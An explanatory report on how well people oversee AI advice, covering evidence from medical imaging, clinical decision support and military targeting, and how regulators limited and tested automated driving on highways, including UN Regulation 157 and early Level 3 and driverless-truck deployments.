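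Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know better when to trust the machine. If so, human approval works worst where the AI outperforms staff, which is also where institutions have the most to gain from the AI and most want to buy it. More than 95% of the systems in the analysis left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output, so the finding applies directly to advisory AI. Only three experiments divided the parts of the task between the AI and people in advance.

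In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI, which had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, were associated with larger gains over people alone.

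Those last two findings are correlations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked the AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage. A more basic limit is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Most experimenters have tested whether AI helps people. That is the right comparison where law or ethics rules out full automation, but it can't show whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

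### Trust, volume and lost practice

Most experiments last hours or weeks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system, using data on 117,063 scans. Between 2019 and 2022, the hospital system introduced an AI tool at eight sites to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert.

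In the first year the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI had flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the rate fell because the radiologists learned from experience that the flags were usually right or because they became less willing to question them. Individual radiologists also varied, from rejecting half of the AI's positive findings to accepting nearly all of them.

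Follow-up scans help only a little in showing whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, radiologists and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the later scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared the clot between scans. Fewer than 4% of patients had a second scan.

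People reasonably come to trust a machine that is usually right, which is why their growing trust is hard to prevent. Suppose a radiologist checks 40 AI results a day. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she encounters an error every two or three working days on average. At 0.1%, she encounters one every 25 working days and gets no practice at recognising errors in between.

Volume and time pressure add to the problem, and AI can increase both. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut two radiologists' average reading time per mammogram from 21 seconds to 13. They raised fewer false alarms but also detected 7% fewer cancers. A hospital may fill the saved time with more scans. In the pulmonary embolism study, the average radiologist's monthly number of these scans rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from order to diagnosis held steady and patients'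 death rates hardly changed. Heavier use of AI does not necessarily mean worse care, but death rates are a crude measure of how carefully someone read a scan.

People who rely on AI for long enough may lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an inspection of the bowel by camera. They looked only at examinations done without AI. In these, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

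The doctors may have lost the habit of searching for themselves, but the study was observational and other things had changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Fatigue or haste could therefore explain some of the decline.

A prospective Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3%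 after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was about the same as the rate before AI. Among six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change.

The Norwegian trial weakens the case that AI erodes skill, but it is not conclusive. It used a different measure from the Polish study, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase. Its margin of error is consistent with a modest loss or gain of skill. Learning with AI may help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, though the study included only six doctors.

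### A Swedish screening programme

The best evidence in favour of AI-assisted checking comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

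Earlier results, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed that reading work fell by 44% and cancer detection rose by 29%, with no increase in false positives. But a screening programme can detect more cancers by finding ones that would never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

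Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AusDoc's headline gave this as a 12% fall, but chance could easily account for the difference, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it did. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

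These results are consistent with the British readers' overlooking cancers that their AI had missed, if the AI misses few cancers. If it misses 10 in every 100, a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% on those ten would mean about three more missed cancers. Radiologists would more than make up for this if the AI's marks helped them find four more among the other 90.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship see most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits in which the clinician had access to a tool called AI Consult with visits in which the clinician did not, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. AI Consult uses an OpenAI language model to review the clinician's notes during the visit.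 A green light means no concern, and a yellow light offers optional advice. The clinician must view and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but may still reject it.

Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that the clinicians were learning from the tool, not just obeying it.

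An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. Penda then considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs as soon as the clinician finishes a section of the record. Penda also made the red alerts less sensitive, because clinicians began to ignore them when there were too many.

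Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in patients' own reports. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

Agweyu and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, which was not a significant difference. The adjusted estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect. The quality of clinical decisions improved, according to the University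 of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Failures were so rare that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit, the medical reference service epocrates reported. The tool appears to be safe and to reduce recorded errors, but it is still unknown whether it makes patients healthier.

### Who looks first, and at which cases

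In Nairobi the clinician reached a diagnosis before the AI commented on it, while the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment saw the AI's grade along with the image and had no answer of their own to compare it with. Someone who has already written down a diagnosis can treat a conflicting suggestion as a reason to look again, and if the AI misses something, she has still done her own search. But making a diagnosis first may not be enough. In one of the three designs Agarwal and colleagues used, radiologists assessed patients before seeing the AI's predictions, and the AI still brought no average gain across the whole experiment.

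The Swedish radiologists did not work in that order, because the AI scored every mammogram before anyone read it. The Swedish and Kenyan arrangements both directed people's attention to where errors were most likely. In Sweden a second radiologist read the riskiest mammograms, and in Kenya only the most serious concerns interrupted a visit. Neither arrangement required anyone to approve a long run of similar recommendations. The Swedish programme also gave the AI a small autonomous role, since its score determined, without anyone's approval, whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram.

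That fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that human-AI combinations do better when people and AI divide the work. No trial described here varied only the order of reading or only the choice of cases, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. Both programmes also compared AI-assisted people with people working without AI, a comparison that usually favours the combination, and neither tested the AI alone.

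### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

Many laws address the risks of government algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot. Such rules therefore provide little protection, yet they let an agency defend a tool too unreliable or controversial to run alone by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When the tool causes harm, the blame falls on the official who approved its output rather than on the managers who bought it or the company that built it.

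Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. He did not want to replace the official with a fully automatic system.

One reply to Green is that the evidence has become more favourable since 2022. The Swedish trial showed that a well-designed division of work can match or improve on two human readers. The trial weakens Green's claim about what people can do but supports his remedy, because the researchers tested their arrangement on more than 100,000 women before recommending that health services consider it. Most agencies that have officials check machine advice have no comparable evidence.

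A stronger objection is that requiring proof could leave a worse process in place when an agency can't afford a trial, because nobody requires evidence for the old one. Officials working without algorithms make mistakes too, and the meta-analyses found that people usually do better with AI than without it. Green's test would be fairer if it also applied to existing practice. An official who catches few errors may still be worth having, because someone refused a benefit then has a person to question.

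### Maven and the Minab school strike

Armed forces face the same problems at greater speed and with irreversible results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that automation bias is a particular challenge in military operations and that it can harm bystanders as well as users. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

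A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. Seven people working around the clock could still spend ten minutes on each, and analysts may have studied many of the sites before the war, so the rate alone does not show that nobody checked. To judge how well people checked the targets, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed them, how long they took, what information they could see and how often they rejected a target.

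One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause has not been established. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

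The reported causes would call for different remedies. If officers accepted a recommendation despite having better information that contradicted it, that would be an error of commission, which more time or fewer targets might have prevented. If the intelligence was out of date and the reviewers had nothing newer, a careful check against the same records could still have confirmed the mistake. To catch it, they would have needed a recent image of the site or a report from someone who knew it was a school.

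## Why limited-access highways were chosen for automated driving

If people often miss a machine's errors, an institution can instead confine the machine to places where it should make few. Regulators did this when they first let drivers look away from the road, limiting them to limited-access highways. Fewer kinds of situations arise there than on other roads, but traffic is fast, which leaves less time to deal with anything that goes wrong.

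### What the road design removes

Driving in a town is difficult largely because drivers have to predict what other people will do. An oncoming car may turn across the lane, or a child may step out from behind a van. A limited-access highway removes most of these possibilities. A barrier or a strip of land separates the two directions of traffic. With no junctions, the software doesn't have to judge gaps in crossing traffic or obey signals, and it has no pedestrians or cyclists to predict. Lanes are wide, curves are gentle and markings follow a national pattern, so software that can interpret one stretch of road can usually interpret the next.

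Separating the directions of traffic also gives a car more time to react. A car travelling at 130 km/h behind a truck doing 90 km/h gains on it at 40 km/h and takes nine seconds to close a gap of 100 metres. Two cars approaching each other at 90 km/h each would close the same gap in two seconds.

Road design does not remove every hazard. People get out of broken-down cars, trucks shed their loads, and drivers occasionally enter by an exit ramp. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs Level 3 driving on these roads, requires the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it in clear view at speeds up to 60 km/h, and to have a strategy for a vehicle coming the wrong way. It lists fallen loads, roadworks and missing lane markings as events that require the driver to take over. Such events are rare on highways, which is good for safety but gives developers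 few real examples to learn from.

### Deaths per mile

Highways are the safest roads per mile for human drivers. US Interstates had a little over 0.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2019, compared with about 1.1 on all American roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration. British motorways carry about a fifth of the country's traffic but account for about one in twenty road deaths, according to the Department for Transport. A mile on other British roads is therefore, on average, roughly four or five times as deadly as a mile on a motorway.

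The advantage nearly disappears if deaths are counted per hour. Steven Shladover, a veteran transport engineer, wrote in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that American drivers have about one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours of driving across all roads. At 60 miles an hour, the Interstate rate is roughly one death per three million hours. Deaths per mile are the right comparison for someone choosing a route, who has to cover the distance anyway, but a developer asking how long software must run without a fatal mistake should look at hours, and by that measure highways are no easier than other roads.

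These figures describe human drivers, who make different mistakes from machines. They show that people's mistakes are less likely to cause harm on highways, and that an automated car has a high safety standard to match there.

### Stopping distance

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes take effect plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

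Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²), a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 145 metres from 130 km/h. The distance is 3.6 times as long at slightly more than twice the speed because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. At the higher speed, the car must therefore detect hazards much further away, where a tyre or a stationary car appears small in a camera image.

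UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum distance at which the car's sensors must reliably detect what is ahead. The distance rises with the top speed the maker declares.

| Speed | Stopping distance (1 s delay, 6 m/s²) | Detection range required | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 40 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 63 m | 60 m | 2.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 92 m | 90 m | 3.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 145 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

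The required ranges are based on gentler braking, at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for the car to recognise the obstacle and begin to brake. A computer may be able to react that quickly, but a person who is reading cannot.

On a wet road the same range is not enough. If the tyres can provide only 3 m/s² of deceleration, a car that sees 150 metres ahead and reacts in half a second can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 100 km/h or less. The regulation therefore requires the car to lower its maximum speed to suit its actual view and grip.

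Highway automation lacks the simplest safe response to a situation the system cannot interpret, which is to stop and wait. In a town, an automated car can usually do this, and the main consequence is a blocked street. On a fast highway, stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash, because drivers behind do not expect a stationary car there and each of them needs the distances in the table to avoid it.

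### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without further commands from the driver, dates from June 2020 and took effect in January 2021. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The driver can switch the system on only on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier or other separation between opposing traffic. If the car leaves such a road, the system must ask the driver to take over. The limit on road type is therefore built into the car's software as well as stated in its instructions.

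The original limit of 60 km/h in effect restricted the systems to traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted an increase to 130 km/h in June 2022. The change took effect in January 2023. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself during an emergency stop to reach a hard shoulder or a slower lane.

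The first Level 3 systems worked only at low speeds. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, compared the three then on sale. Their makers have since withdrawn some of them. Honda's system, launched in Japan in 2021, worked at up to 50 km/h. The Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems, launched in Germany in 2022 and 2024, worked at up to 60 km/h. If the driver did not respond, Honda's car could move to the shoulder, but the two German cars stopped in their lane with hazard lights on.

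Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver ignores it, events unfold as follows:

1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on its built-in screens stops.
2. Within four seconds the warning becomes stronger and, if the car is moving, includes something the driver can feel.
3. After ten seconds at the earliest, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².
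4. The car stops in the safest place it can reach. If it cannot change lanes, that place is its own lane.

The car keeps driving for the first ten seconds. At a steady 130 km/h it would travel about 360 metres in that time and another 160 metres while braking, more than half a kilometre in total. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres. When the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds.

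At 130 km/h, a car with the minimum detection range reaches an unexpected obstacle about four seconds after first recognising it, so a ten-second takeover request cannot prevent the collision. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself, whether or not it has asked the driver to take over. The software has to handle most emergencies, and the driver's main job is to continue the journey after the system reaches its limits.

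The exception is a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit. The car may then start its emergency stop without the ten-second wait, and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. The person may therefore get the least warning when they are most needed as a safeguard.

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. A camera or other sensor must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car gives a warning and, 15 seconds later, must issue a takeover request. Under these rules, a driver who fell asleep just after a successful check could travel for 55 seconds or more before the car began its emergency stop. At 130 km/h, a car covers almost two kilometres in 55 seconds. The check also shows only that the driver is awake and in position, so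 she can pass it without knowing anything about the traffic around her.

### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis of the evidence, covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Each time ran from the request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from under a second, for people who had to brake at a bright red stop sign, to almost 20 seconds, for people whose car gave them a 60-second countdown.

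Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age made no consistent difference. Conditions that raised the average response time also made response times vary more.

A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), found a similar range and an overall average of 2.72 seconds. That average is well below the ten seconds in the UN regulation, but it partly reflects how much time the experimenters allowed, because drivers tend to use more time when they have it. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with three seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, while those with seven seconds took 3.04.

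The mean takeover time also reveals little about the drivers most likely to crash. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out that individuals may take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from these outliers. If a country's Level 3 cars issue a million takeover requests a year, and drivers need more than ten seconds to respond to only one in 1,000, then 1,000 requests a year will end with a car starting to stop itself on a highway.

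Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where volunteers know they are in an experiment and soon learn to expect a request to take over. A car owner may go months without one, and may well respond more slowly than the volunteers, because practice shortened takeover times in the experiments. People may also react differently to a real truck ahead than to a simulated emergency.

Before touching the controls, a driver who is asked to take over must notice the request, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose a response and move her hands and feet into place. A driver watching a film in the middle lane might hear a chime, grab the wheel within three seconds and steer around a stopped van without having seen the motorcycle beside her. This would count as a good result in an experiment that recorded only takeover time. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory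 Takeover Reminders* (2026), a Level 3 study, notes that fast responses can come with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. It also reports that long periods with little to do make drivers sleepier and less ready, even without a phone or film.

Drivers appear to need more time to take over well than to take over quickly. According to research summarised in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven, and a separate study found that they understood the traffic best with 16 to 30 seconds. Hua and colleagues conclude that ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity, but that a sudden obstacle or an absorbing task may require more. They found no generally accepted safe threshold. They also reviewed studies documenting behaviour worse than distraction, including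 sleeping, leaving the seat and driving drunk.

A driver who has looked away is a weak backup for anything that needs a quick and well-judged response. Level 3 can still work, because a car that can see far enough ahead, brake for itself and reach a safe stopping place seldom needs such a response. Regulators should therefore base approval on what the car does when the driver doesn't respond.

### Level 2 systems on other roads

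Level 2 systems, by contrast, rely on the driver to watch the road all the time. Makers could therefore treat the operational design domain as advice to the driver and let the system run outside it. Shladover's article in Scientific American describes the best-known case, Tesla's Autopilot, which was designed for limited-access freeways but could be used on any road. Ford and General Motors used infrared cameras to check where the driver was looking. Tesla did not, and in December 2023 it agreed with the US road safety regulator to recall cars with Autopilot because of inadequate safeguards against misuse.

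The recall added warnings through a software update, but it did not confine Autopilot to freeways. Shladover argued that regulators should require a "geofence", a software boundary that stops the system from working where nobody has shown it to be safe. People who supervise other reliable machines tend to miss events that the machine does not flag. If they supervise cars the same way, the case for a looser rule is weak, because it assumes that an attentive driver can make up for whatever the system lacks on any road. Unflagged events are also more common on city streets than on freeways, and drivers have less warning of them there.

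*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of Level 2 driving on real roads, points out that many interventions begin with the driver and involve no takeover request from the car. The study therefore had to time them from the moment the system disengaged. When a car does issue a request, it may come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested two cars in situations that exceeded their abilities and made them drift out of their lane. The requests came about half a second before the cars crossed the line.

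Some cars have both levels, so a driver can also mistake one for the other. BMW's 7 Series combined a Level 2 highway assistant with a Level 3 system, and whether the driver had to watch the road depended on which one was on. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, use the term "mode confusion" for a mismatch between what a driver believes the car is doing and what it is doing. UN Regulation 157 guards against one form of it. When a driver switches off the Level 3 system, the car may not automatically switch to a lower level that continues to steer or control the speed. The driver has to take over or deliberately turn on the other system.

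### The 2026 regulations and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. They apply on any kind of road to systems that perform the whole driving task. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, and each country chooses whether to write it into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

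UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object.

Regulation 157 consists largely of numbers a tester can check, such as 46 metres, four seconds and 130 km/h, but the new texts contain few. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the new texts rely less on strict tests with a pass mark than on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use.

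A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a maker claims that its car can drive itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h without unreasonable risk. One part of the argument would be that the car stops for stationary vehicles. The maker might support this with track tests showing that the sensors recognise a vehicle at 150 metres, measurements of braking on wet and dry roads, and simulations of thousands of variations in traffic and light. An assessor can then look for gaps, such as track tests that used only ordinary cars and so don't show that the system would recognise an overturned truck. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, explains that makers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, because no single method is enough.

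Regulators have a statistical reason to accept this kind of argument. Suppose deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *N* is about 3/*r*. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on US Interstates, a maker would need about 550 million miles without a death. For roads in general, it would need only about 270 million, because human drivers have a higher death rate per mile there. Few makers could drive that far before a launch, and they would have to start again after any software update that changed how the car drives.

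The safety management system concerns the company more than the car. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, describes the system as governing safety from development until after the vehicle is on the road, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor might ask who can delay a release, or what happened after a test driver reported a fault.

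Once their systems are in service, makers must check the safety case against experience by monitoring performance, reporting incidents that affect safety and correcting their assumptions. Because deaths are rare, makers also need earlier signs of danger. GlobalAutoRegs describes a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that tested two such signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 separates crashes perfectly from normal driving, distance scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. A maker that saw its cars following too closely could act before anyone was hurt.

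All this evidence must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 already used that standard for situations its numerical requirements did not cover. The new texts rely on it much more, although it is imprecise. Draft advice in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they define such a driver and does not presume that any one method is better than another. Two companies could therefore measure their systems against different hypothetical drivers, and an approval authority would have to judge whether each driver was careful enough.

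The handover to a person, the weak point in Level 3, was still under discussion in the autumn. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed that a car should reduce its control gradually during a handover, check whether the person is driving safely, and take back full control if not.

The new approach also lets the maker propose the kinds of road on which its system will drive. Regulation 157 permits automated lane keeping only on roads that meet its description, whatever evidence a maker has about others. Regulation 185 defines its scope by type of vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The maker describes the operational design domain, including the kinds of road, and must then show that the system is safe within it. A company could therefore seek approval for city streets, but it would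 not be guaranteed approval even for a motorway.

This is a more sensible way to set limits in principle, because road type is only a rough measure of how difficult the driving is. A quiet street at 20 km/h may be easier for a car than a motorway at 130 km/h in heavy rain. But a fixed rule is simple to enforce and doesn't rely on officials to find the flaw in a long technical argument written by the company that wants approval, so it may be safer for an authority with few experts. Highways may also remain a common first choice for privately owned cars, since a maker that excludes junctions, cyclists and oncoming traffic has far fewer claims to prove.

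## What happened when vehicles drove themselves on highways

Three kinds of vehicle have driven themselves on public highways while nobody inside had to watch the road: private cars with a Level 3 system, long-distance trucks, and robotaxis (driverless taxis). By late 2026 the two German makers of Level 3 cars had dropped their systems, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had suspended its freeway rides twice in one year. Driverless trucks had a cleaner record, but over far fewer miles.

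### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Mercedes-Benz offered its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. In Germany, Mercedes raised the system's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h. The American version worked only in California and Nevada and only up to 40 miles an hour (64 km/h), according to WardsAuto, a trade publication. BMW's Personal Pilot, offered on the 7 Series, kept its 60 km/h limit.

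Mercedes and BMW left their Level 3 systems out of their updated 2026 models. BMW's system, Personal Pilot, needed lidar, a costly sensor that measures distance with laser light, yet it did not work at normal motorway speeds, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. BMW replaced it with a Level 2 system that steers hands-free at up to 130 km/h but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Personal Pilot cost €6,000, while BMW charges €1,450 for the newer system on its iX3.

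A rough calculation shows why few people would pay the higher price. For a driver who spends 20 minutes in motorway jams on each of 220 working days a year and keeps the car for five years, Personal Pilot would cost about €16 for each hour in which the driver could look away. A driver who meets one 20-minute jam a week would pay almost €70 an hour. Bad weather would raise both figures by making the system unavailable.

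S&P Global, a market research company, also cites weak demand and slow regulation as causes. Countries have to write the UN rules on Level 3 into national law before anyone can use it there, and only a few, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so. In the United States, Mercedes faced a separate approval process in each state. Makers also take on legal liability while a Level 3 system is driving. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, and BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make a profit.

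S&P Global concludes that the first Level 3 systems worked technically but made no commercial sense. Too few cars had the systems to show whether they were safe. The limits that made Level 3 acceptable to regulators also removed most of its value to drivers, because a system that works only in traffic jams is off for most of a motorway journey.

The replacement is cheaper and more useful, but it depends on the driver's attention at more than twice the speed. People often miss what a reliable machine fails to flag, so the replacement is not obviously safer, even with the constant driver monitoring that UN rules for such systems require. Mercedes has not abandoned Level 3 altogether. WardsAuto reports that it is developing a version for speeds up to 81 miles an hour (130 km/h), which will need duplicate steering, braking and power systems so that the car can cope with a failure while the driver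 is looking elsewhere.

### China's first Level 3 permits

China was opening its roads to Level 3 vehicles as the German makers withdrew. On 15 December 2025, its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models, one for congested city roads and one for expressways (武, 2026, *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, in the business news outlet Yicai). The permits cover pilot schemes in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing.

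In Germany a customer could buy a Level 3 car and use it wherever the system's conditions allowed. The Chinese ministry first chose the models and the areas, which lets officials observe a limited number of cars before allowing more. It also included congested city roads, which the UN regulation on automated lane keeping rules out.

A mandatory Chinese national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars will follow on 1 July 2027. Chinese carmakers had hesitated to sell Level 3 cars widely because no national law settled who was responsible for violations and accidents. A draft law of August 2026 addresses part of that problem. These developments do not show that Chinese buyers will pay more for Level 3 than German buyers did.

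### Driverless trucks in Texas

A freight company has more to gain from highway automation than a commuter does. Level 3 gives a car's owner some spare time in traffic, while a Level 4 truck can save the company a driver's wages and keep moving when a driver would have to rest.

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, began driverless commercial deliveries between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reports that later software releases added night driving, a route from Fort Worth to El Paso and, in February 2026, a route of about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which is farther than a solo driver can legally drive in a day's work.

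Aurora passed 100,000 driverless miles in 2025 with five trucks in regular service, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). It had reached 250,000 miles by January 2026 and, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), 440,000 by June. As of January, Aurora reported no collisions attributable to its system. This does not rule out collisions that Aurora blames on other drivers, and it relies on the company's own judgement of fault.

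OOIDA, a truckers' association, complained to the US Department of Transportation in October 2025 that mostly voluntary reporting leaves the public "in the dark" about self-driving systems. Its members compete with driverless trucks and so have a stake in the matter, but the complaint has some merit because a count of collisions is hard to interpret unless outsiders also know about near misses and the conditions in which the trucks drove.

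Weather was the most important of those conditions. Fog, rain and strong wind kept Aurora's trucks off the road about 40% of the time in 2025. Staying parked was a sensible way to stay within the trucks' operational design domain, but it means the first year's record covers mostly good weather. Aurora's February software lets the trucks drive in worse conditions, and the earlier miles are weak evidence of how well they will do so.

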